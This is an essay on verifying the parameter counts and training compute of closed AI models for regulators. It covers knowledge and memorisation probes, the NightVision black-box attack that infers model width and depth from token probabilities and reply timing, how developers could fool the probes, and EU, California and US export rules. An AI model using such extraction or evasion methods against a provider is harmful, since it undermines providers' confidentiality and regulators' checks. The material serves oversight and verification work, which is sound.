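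To estimate the size of a closed model, Li solves the equation for N. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6 per cent, which gives 4.7 trillion parameters. Li tested the method by leaving out each open model in turn and estimating its size from the rest. Half the estimates were within a factor of 1.48 of the true size, and the 90 per cent interval extends a factor of 3.2 in each direction. For GPT-5.5, that interval runs from 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters. It is probably too narrow, because very few of the reference models have more than a trillion parameters.

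For the 41 mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count predicted the score better than the active count (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). This makes sense because an expert that is idle for one question may hold the answer to another. Sturb and LawrenceC think the narrow range of active counts in the sample exaggerates the gap. Still, a regulator should compare the estimate with a declared total parameter count.

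A calibration like this would soon go out of date if developers learned to store more facts in each parameter, but so far they don't seem to have done so. Li found no clear change in scores at a given size among open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Sturb and LawrenceC got the same result from an earlier version of the data under every variation they tried. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, rose by about two percentage points a month at a given size, so that test would be useless for estimating size.

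The estimates for the largest closed models are much less stable. In the first version of the study, Li subtracted a point for each wrong answer and put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC found that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it didn't, and that about 9 per cent of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. When they corrected both problems, the estimate fell to about 1.5 trillion. Li agreed that the method could not yet reliably size closed models. The revised version counts correct answers without penalising wrong ones, and puts GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion.

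### Lower bounds from famous texts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's size from how well it has memorised popular texts, so the tester doesn't have to write and grade questions. It uses 37 texts that nearly every developer's training data should include, such as the Bible, *Hamlet* and *Alice in Wonderland*. The tester shows the model a fragment of 4 to 24 tokens and asks for the next word. Larger models have memorised more of these texts, so they guess correctly more often. Testing one model takes 123,000 short queries.

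Nikolić combines the results for all the texts and fragment lengths into a single number z, chosen to separate the models as widely as possible, and fits

N = 41.18 × e^(0.62z),

with N again in billions. On 19 dense open models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, the R² was 0.95. When Nikolić left out each model in turn, every estimate was within a factor of two. (Two of the 19 are versions of Llama 3.1 405B, so leaving one out still left its twin in the calibration.) Halving the estimate gives a cautious lower bound.

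A second test compares the closed model with each dense open model, text by text, and uses the size of the largest open model that the closed model clearly beats. When this test indicated that one model was larger than another, it was correct about 90 per cent of the time. The final lower bound is the higher of the two tests' results.

Nikolić then tried the method on 16 mixture-of-experts models and reports that every bound was below the true total, at between 11 and 86 per cent of it. The 86 per cent figure, for WizardLM-2 8x22B, is doubtful. Nikolić lists that model at 176 billion parameters, or 8 times 22 billion, but it is a fine-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B, which Li lists at 141 billion. The total is lower because the experts share some parameters. The bound of 151 billion was therefore slightly too high, and the method probably succeeded for 15 of the 16 models.

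Both studies tested some of the same open mixture-of-experts models:

| Model | Total parameters | Li's estimate | Nikolić's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 1.3 trillion | 222 billion |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 400 billion | 333 billion | 111 billion |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 300 billion | 73 billion | 44 billion |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 35 billion | 35 billion |
| Qwen3-Next | 80 billion | 106 billion | 35 billion |

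Nikolić's bounds are safer evidence that a declared size is too low, but a developer could understate a model's size by a factor of three or more without contradicting them. The second test also can't give a bound above 405 billion, the size of the largest dense model in the set.

### Hidden width, from 2024 to NightVision

The third approach infers parts of the architecture from the model's outputs. A language model's last step is to multiply a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width, by a fixed table to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The lists of scores can therefore vary in at most d independent directions, however many prompts a tester sends. In 2024, Carlini et al. and Finlayson et al. separately used this fact to recover the width of closed models. Both relied on a setting that let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, which most providers have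 since removed or restricted.

Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, present an attack called NightVision that works without the setting. It needs only the probability of each token the model actually picks and the time the model takes to reply. It has three steps:

1. The tester sends thousands of strange prompts, mixing things like Braille, emoji and mathematical symbols, so that the model's next token is close to random. The tester repeats each prompt up to a million times, until enough of the same tokens have turned up for many of the prompts, and then counts the independent directions to estimate the width.
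2. The tester measures how long the model takes to start replying to long prompts. This time grows roughly with L × ℓ² × d, where L is the number of layers and ℓ is the length of the prompt, so the width and the timing together give the number of layers.
3. The tester puts both numbers into a formula much like the one that gives Llama 3.1 405B's parameter count.

NightVision's width estimates were off by 23 per cent on average across 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters. For models above 3 billion parameters, its estimates of the parameter count were off by about 53 per cent on average when the tester knew the true width, and by about 65 per cent when the tester used NightVision's width estimates instead.

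The attack typically used about 4 × 10^11 tokens per model. At a dollar per million tokens, that would cost $400,000, and the provider would surely notice the traffic. The formula also has no term for multiple experts, so it would miss most of the parameters in a model like Kimi K3.

A regulator with legal powers could get the width much more cheaply by ordering the provider to return the full list of scores for each prompt. For a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B, slightly more than 16,384 prompts should be enough. The provider would have to cooperate but wouldn't have to hand over the weights, and the result would show whether the width behind a declared parameter count was correct.

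### A declaration of 100 billion parameters

Suppose a developer declares that its closed model has 100 billion parameters in total. On Li's line, a model of that size should score about 56 per cent, but this one scores 68.4 per cent, or roughly 160 more correct answers than expected. That score gives an estimate of about 600 billion parameters. Dividing by 3.2 gives a low end of about 190 billion, which is still nearly twice the declared figure.

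If the errors followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a model with 100 billion parameters would score this high only about 0.6 per cent of the time. Large errors seem to be more common than that in practice. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, but its score corresponds to 1.5 trillion, and the low end of the interval is about 475 billion. A regulator that treated the interval as proof would have wrongly accused DeepSeek of understating its model's size. The low end of a 90 per cent interval should be above the true figure for about one honest developer in 20.

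Nikolić's method is a cheap second check, and a lower bound above 100 billion parameters would strengthen the case. But the two results are not fully independent, because both depend on how much the model has memorised. A developer could get high results on both tests by training an unusually large share of its model's parameters to recall text.

The two figures may also differ for an innocent reason. The developer might have declared active parameters, in which case the figures measure different things. The model might also have looked up the answers. A small model with a search engine can answer obscure questions whose answers it hasn't stored, so the test is valid only with search and other retrieval tools turned off. An outside tester can't be sure that the provider hasn't secretly connected one. Li finds some reassurance in the hardest tier, where no model answered more than about 28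 per cent of the questions, since a model with a search engine should do far better. A regulator could insist on running the test on a machine with no network connection, but it would then need the developer's help and could ask for an exact proof of the parameter count instead.

The questions may also be in the model's training data. AIMS's *IKP*, an entry on a Stanford website, lists the 1,400 questions under an open licence and says that models' responses to each one are public. A developer could train on them by accident, which would make its model look larger than it is. A regulator would need new questions that it keeps private. According to Li, generating a new set from the same public databases takes only a few hours of computing.

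### Why a low estimate does not clear a developer

If the developer declares 100 billion parameters and the probe also estimates 100 billion, the match is only weak evidence that the declaration is true, because a large model can easily score low on the probe.

Refusals are the most common reason. Li counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and some developers train their models to say it often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6 per cent, which corresponds to 1.1 trillion parameters on Li's line. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1 per cent, which corresponds to 49 billion. On the fifth tier, the older model refused 15 per cent of the questions and the newer one 85 per cent. Nikolić, whose first prompt tells the model to give its best guess if it is unsure, got a lower bound of 405 billion for Claude Sonnet 4. That is more than twice the top of Li's interval, so at least one result must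 be badly wrong, and the refusals suggest that it is Li's.

Later training can have a similar effect. Hermes 3 405B is a version of Llama 3.1 405B that another company trained further. It has the same number of parameters, but its score corresponds to only 22 billion. The score can also depend on the settings. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, is estimated at 2.2 trillion with reasoning before it answers and at 181 billion without.

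All of these results came from models whose developers were not trying to hide anything. A developer who wanted to hide a model's size could add a hidden instruction to refuse obscure questions, or train the model to refuse them, and customers who mostly use the model for programming would hardly notice. Suppressing famous texts would take more work, but Nikolić does not claim that the method can withstand it. A developer could also send factual questions to a small model and difficult tasks to a large one, and the test would measure only the small model.

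Even honest developers may train future models to store fewer obscure facts, since these have little commercial value and a model with web search can look them up. Such models would look smaller than they are, and correcting for this would require recalibrating on new open models trained in the same way.

A high estimate from the probes is a reason to question a low declaration. A low estimate adds little evidence because it doesn't prove that the model is small, so the probes can't expose a developer that exaggerates its model's size.

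### What is still secret

Outsiders can already learn something about a model's size, which developers usually call a trade secret when they object to proving a size bound. Suppose a competitor initially knows only that a model has between 10 billion and 10 trillion parameters, a range of about ten doublings. Li's 90 per cent interval narrows this to about 3.4 doublings. The competitor would often learn less from a proof that the model has fewer than 500 billion parameters than it had already learned from the probe, and sometimes it would learn nothing new.

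An error of 23 per cent in the estimated width leaves many possible designs, so the exact parameter count and dimensions remain uncertain, and it is still worth hiding the dimensions in a commitment. A model's size is also much harder to estimate if the model refuses most obscure questions.

Providers could respond to NightVision as they did to the 2024 attacks, by removing token probabilities from their public services. The other two methods would be much harder to stop, because customers expect a model to answer factual questions and continue a sentence.

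None of the three methods measures training compute, which depends on the active parameter count and the amount of training text. The model that the probe put at 600 billion parameters, with an interval of 190 billion to 1.9 trillion, could be dense, with all its parameters active, or a mixture of experts as sparse as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with about 3 per cent active. It might have trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, like Llama 3.1 405B, or on 33 trillion, like DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Multiplying six by the active parameters and the training tokens gives a range of about 5 × 10^23 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP, which runs from a twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 to four times the former US threshold of 10^26.

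## Using a verified claim in a licence or a regulatory report

As of December 2026, neither the EU nor California has a procedure for accepting a cryptographic proof or a chip's attestation of a model's size. US export law has had no size threshold for weights since the Bureau of Industry and Security removed entry 4E091 in November. The EU does collect parameter counts and training compute, and it lets developers choose how to work out the latter. A developer could attach a proof to its documents today, but officials would not have to take it into account.

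### What the EU asks developers to report

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The company that puts the model on the EU market (the provider) must then assess and reduce the model's risks to society, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will.

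The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run begins, because providers have allocated the compute by then. Providers give the estimate to two significant figures in their notification and describe the method. A provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced despite its training compute, but it has to supply evidence and comply in the meantime. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

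A provider whose estimate is below 10^25 should keep tracking the total, but it does not have to notify anyone. The Commission therefore receives notifications from providers who say they exceed the threshold, but not from those who say they are below it, who are the only ones that need to prove an upper bound.

The Act's documentation duties fill part of this gap. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must keep technical documentation, unless an exemption for open-source models applies. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice includes a template for this, the *Model Documentation Form*, which gives different readers different levels of detail:

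| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | at least two significant figures | size bracket | size bracket |
| Training compute | at least two significant figures | order of magnitude | nothing |
| Amount of training data | at least two significant figures | at least one significant figure | nothing |
| Training time | days elapsed and chip-days | one of four ranges | nothing |
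| Hash or web address identifying the model | yes | yes | no |

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has to request the versions meant for it and the national authorities. Companies building on the model should get theirs without asking.

There are eight size brackets, with boundaries at 500 million, 5 billion, 15 billion, 50 billion, 100 billion, 500 billion and 1 trillion parameters. They would suit a range proof because they are few, fixed in advance and the same for every developer.

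A verified compute figure could also help companies that modify someone else's model, since they can use up to a third of the original's training compute before they take on a provider's duties. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure must use a default, which for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A third of the published figure for Llama 3.1 405B is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the default. A proven lower bound on the original's compute would be enough to use the higher limit.

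### Who can demand evidence in the EU

The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Under *Article 91* (as amended up to 27 July 2026), it can request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that is not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under *Article 92*, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so. Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information is enough to incur such a fine.

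According to the law firm Cooley, the July amendments postponed some duties for high-risk AI systems and banned some further practices. The amended text still contains these powers.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can order access to a model's weights, its source code and the machines that host it, up to the level of access the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. It can reopen a case that it closed on the basis of false information. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

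Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their extra duties. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

### California's law and a revoked federal order

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It does not require them to report the number of operations or the parameter count. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a public report on each new model, covering details such as its languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their risk assessments. A developer that concludes its model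 took 9 × 10^25 operations does not have to publish a report, and SB 53 gives no agency a specific power to ask for the calculation.

The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. A false compute figure would probably fall outside that ban unless it formed part of a statement about risk. The law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation and applies only to the large developers. An earlier version of the bill set it at $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

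The California Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered. It could use that review to recommend a standard form of evidence for developers who say their training compute is below 10^26 operations.

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The lower threshold would have included some of the small specialised models that 4E091 did not cover. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

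### An EU report with a proof of its size bracket

Suppose a company sells access to a closed-weight, dense model with 120 billion parameters, which it trained on 12 trillion tokens. Pre-training took 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND formula. The company declares that the model is in the bracket of 100 to 500 billion parameters and below the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

It commits to the weights with a Merkle root and to the model's dimensions with a salted commitment. It then proves that the weights fit the dimensions and that the parameter count N satisfies

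100 × 10^9 ≤ N ≤ 500 × 10^9.

Proving that a model's size N is between 100 billion and 500 billion takes two range proofs, one for N − 100 billion (here 20 billion) and one for 500 billion − N (here 380 billion), with each difference written in 39 binary digits. A reader of the proof learns the model's general design and its size bracket, which the company has to tell its customers anyway.

A developer can meet the bracket's lower limit by padding a model with useless parameters, but this hardly matters here because claiming a higher bracket doesn't free anyone from a duty. The top bracket, for models above 1 trillion parameters, has no upper limit, so developers of models like Kimi K3 would have nothing useful to prove. The AI Office could accept their size claims without proof.

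The form defines model size only as "the total number of parameters", so the company has to state its counting rule. A sensible rule would count every learned value, including all the experts in a mixture of experts, count shared tables once, and include every adapter the company sells. The choice of rule changes the model's size bracket only if the model is close to a boundary.

The AI Office should keep both commitments and record the date it received them. The form's hash field is a natural place for the Merkle root. The company keeps the weights, the dimensions and the salt. Because the AI Office is entitled to the parameter count itself, the company can give it the dimensions and the salt in confidence, and an official can recompute the commitment and the count in minutes. The AI Office therefore doesn't need the zero-knowledge proof. The proof is for national authorities and customers,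 who get only the bracket and would otherwise have to trust the company.

The AI Office has access to the hosting machines, so it can check that the deployed model matches the commitment by picking a machine at random and recomputing the Merkle root from the weights on it. It could also spot-check short replies with FlashProve. Customers have no right to inspect the machines, so they would have to rely on such proofs or on a server that attests which weights it has loaded.

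Fine-tuning changes the weights but usually not how many there are. Each released version therefore needs a new Merkle root and a proof that the new weights fit the old dimensions. The company needs a new bracket proof only if it adds layers, experts or adapters.

The European Commission treats everything the provider does after the main pre-training run as part of the same model's life, so its total training compute keeps growing. This company can add only 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 16 per cent of the pre-training compute, before it crosses the threshold and has two weeks to notify. The bracket proof would still be valid afterwards, but it would not show that the model's legal status had changed.

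An inspection should follow if the company cannot produce a proof or if the root on a serving machine does not match. A credible whistleblower is also a good reason to inspect. If a knowledge probe like Li's gives a range entirely above 500 billion parameters, the AI Office should at least ask questions.

The AI Office can also check the company's own figures against each other. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP takes about 250,000 H100-days, so a company that reported 600,000 would have to explain the other 350,000. But the form requires chip-days to only one significant figure. An entry of 3 × 10^5 could represent anything from 250,000 to 350,000 chip-days, which corresponds to a range of 8.5 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and spans the threshold. The permitted error of 30 per cent causes the same difficulty for any compute estimate above 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The AI Office should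 ask for exact chip records whenever an estimate is that close to the threshold.

If everything agrees, the AI Office accepts the bracket and treats the model as one without systemic risk until the company reports more training. It bases the systemic-risk decision only on the compute figures, so this proof is much less useful to the AI Office than to the company's customers.

The company bears most of the cost of an error. For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million. The company has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and it can be fined for an honest mistake only if it was negligent. A bug in the proof software would raise the question of negligence, which is a good reason to use software that other people have checked.

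### A licence exemption below 10^26 operations

Suppose the US government restored a licence requirement for exports of closed weights and exempted any model whose developer could show that its training took fewer than 10^26 operations. Developers would then have to support their claim that a model was below the threshold, whereas under 4E091 they decided this for themselves.

Most developers should be able to show with purchase records and cloud bills that their training stayed below 10^26 operations, because they never had enough chips to reach that number. This is harder for a developer that used, say, 8,000 H100s for 200 days on both a model and other work, and that declares a training run of 4 × 10^25 operations starting from random weights.

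Inspectors can account for 85 per cent of the chip time. In the other 15 per cent, at 50 per cent utilisation and using 8-bit numbers, the chips could have performed another 2.05 × 10^25 operations. The agency adds an allowance of 10^25 for chips it does not know about, equal to about 1,200 H100s running for the same 200 days with 16-bit numbers. The upper bound on the model's training compute is then

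4 × 10^25 + 2.05 × 10^25 + 10^25 ≈ 7.1 × 10^25,

and the model qualifies. The statement on file should be that training the weights behind this commitment took fewer than 10^26 operations, assuming no more than 10^25 on undeclared chips. The allowance is a judgement about how well the developer could hide hardware, so the agency should state it openly.

No single proof can establish all of this. To check the declared run, inspectors would currently have to repeat random segments of the training on a trusted cluster. The zero-knowledge design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues could eventually replace that step.

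The counting rule should cover the operations that the model's mathematics requires, including those in all later training, but not repeated calculations. It should also include the compute used to generate unpublished synthetic text. I would leave out the compute used to train the model that wrote the text, because that model may belong to a company the exporter cannot question. However, a developer could then stay below 10^26 operations by distilling a much larger model.

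The agency files the Merkle root with the exemption and publishes it in a dated public log, so neither side can replace it later. The developer keeps the weights and training transcripts for five years, as 4E091 would have required for ordinary records.

Weights travel over networks and don't pass through customs, so the matching has to happen at both ends:

1. Before the transfer, a program in a trusted execution environment reads the weights, checks them against the Merkle root and encrypts them.
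2. If the developer wants to export a compressed copy, the same program does the compression and signs a hash of the result. This links the copy to the original without counting as training.
3. The foreign server receives the decryption key only after attesting that it runs approved software.
4. Each time that server restarts, it reports the hash of the weights it has loaded.

These steps show that the declared export contains the right weights. The developer still has the originals and could secretly send another model by another route, as it could under any export control.

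The gap between the bound and the threshold, 2.9 × 10^25 operations, works as a budget for further training. The developer reports the compute used for every exported update, and the agency deducts it. The agency should also deduct unexplained chip time since the last review, or the developer could do the extra training later. A full recheck seems reasonable once the developer has used half the budget. The approved software on the foreign server should be unable to train the model, since otherwise the agency would need to account for the customer's compute as well.

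An inspection should follow a mismatched hash, a purchase of chips missing from the developer's list, or a snapshot in a chip's memory that fits no declared run. A model that is much more capable than others trained with similar compute should also lead to an inspection, although better training methods could explain the difference.

If the agency wrongly exempts a model, the public bears the risk because the agency cannot recall the weights. The developer loses time and perhaps a customer if the agency wrongly refuses an exemption. If inspectors had been able to account for only 60 per cent of the chip time, the bound for this model would have been 1.05 × 10^26, and an honest developer would have failed because of poor records. A developer that fails should therefore go through an ordinary licence application, and only a false statement should lead to a penalty.

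### Shared verification or a confidential audit

Harack wants governments and companies to build verification as shared infrastructure. A developer could use one system to show compliance with company standards, national laws and international agreements, which should cost less than satisfying each separately. He cites as evidence of feasibility a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which each party could inspect the code before it ran on private data from several organisations. He thinks their approach could work at scale today, but expects a more complete system to take a few years of research and engineering.

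A shared verification system would help less with size claims than his argument suggests. A single commitment to the weights could serve every regulator, but the EU and the former US rule counted synthetic data and distillation differently, so each would need its own calculation. A shared system also would not solve the problem of undeclared chips.

An inspector could check the model's size instead of relying on a zero-knowledge proof. The AI Office can already order access to weights. Under the European Commission's regulation, the AI Office's outside experts must keep business secrets confidential and maintain proper security. The Commission also checks their contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. An expert who has the model's dimensions can calculate the parameter count by hand, so a zero-knowledge proof seems like a complicated way to verify it.

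Harack answers that people remember what they see. Both sides can read a program line by line to confirm that it outputs only a verdict, but they can't check what an inspector remembers. This is a serious concern for training code and data, which contain ideas a competitor could use, but less so for a few dimensions, which the developer may have to disclose to the AI Office anyway.

I think a confidential audit is better than a proof for verifying a parameter count within one jurisdiction. It is cheap, the law already provides for it, and the inspector can ask follow-up questions. Proofs are more useful when whoever relies on the claim, such as a customer or a foreign government, has no right to see the model. Rival states may have little reason to trust each other's promises of confidentiality. Harack suggests that they jointly run a secure data centre, where one side's code could check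 the other's data against earlier commitments.

The two approaches also combine well, since an inspector could watch an attested counting program run and leave with only its result. Inspectors will have to visit data centres and read purchase records anyway to verify training compute.

### Thirty-six people

According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the EU unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect. The unit has to deal with every leading developer and with much more than model size. The European Commission expected outside evaluators to use inconsistent methods at first. It is reasonable to doubt that the unit could also judge a new proof system.

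Supporters of proofs can reply that proofs save staff time once somebody has approved the system. A computer can check a FlashProve proof in seconds, and the same checking program works for every developer that uses the system. The Commission can hire independent experts to examine that program once, whereas each confidential audit needs its own staff.

That reply is convincing for a parameter count, where the formula fits on one line. It is much less convincing for training compute, because officials would have to understand what the proof leaves out, such as chips in another building. An agency without that expertise might treat a valid proof about the declared run as proof about all of the developer's computing, and would then be worse off than with no proof. Small agencies should probably start with size brackets and chip counts.

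### Free speech and licences for weights

The US Constitution may limit what a licensing agency can do. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections either way.

The closest precedents concern encryption. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was speech and that the export licensing rules for it were an unlawful prior restraint (a requirement to get official permission before speaking). The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

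Programmers write source code partly so that other people can read it, while a training run produces weights that nobody reads directly. This difference could affect the case for protection, which seems strongest when a developer publishes weights for others to study and weaker when a company sends weights to its own server abroad and intends never to show them to anyone.

If courts treated weights as speech, a size threshold would probably be easier to defend than a capability test. Courts are suspicious of licensing systems that let officials decide at their own discretion or based on the speaker's message. A limit of 10^26 operations is a definite number that does not depend on what the model can discuss, whereas a test of whether it can explain how to make a weapon comes much closer to regulating content.

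Speed would be a problem, however. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a prompt decision and quick access to a court. An agency could meet that standard with a proof of parameter count, which takes little time to check, but accounting for 200 days of work by 8,000 chips could take months. The agency would need a fixed deadline and would have to go to court to block the export for longer.
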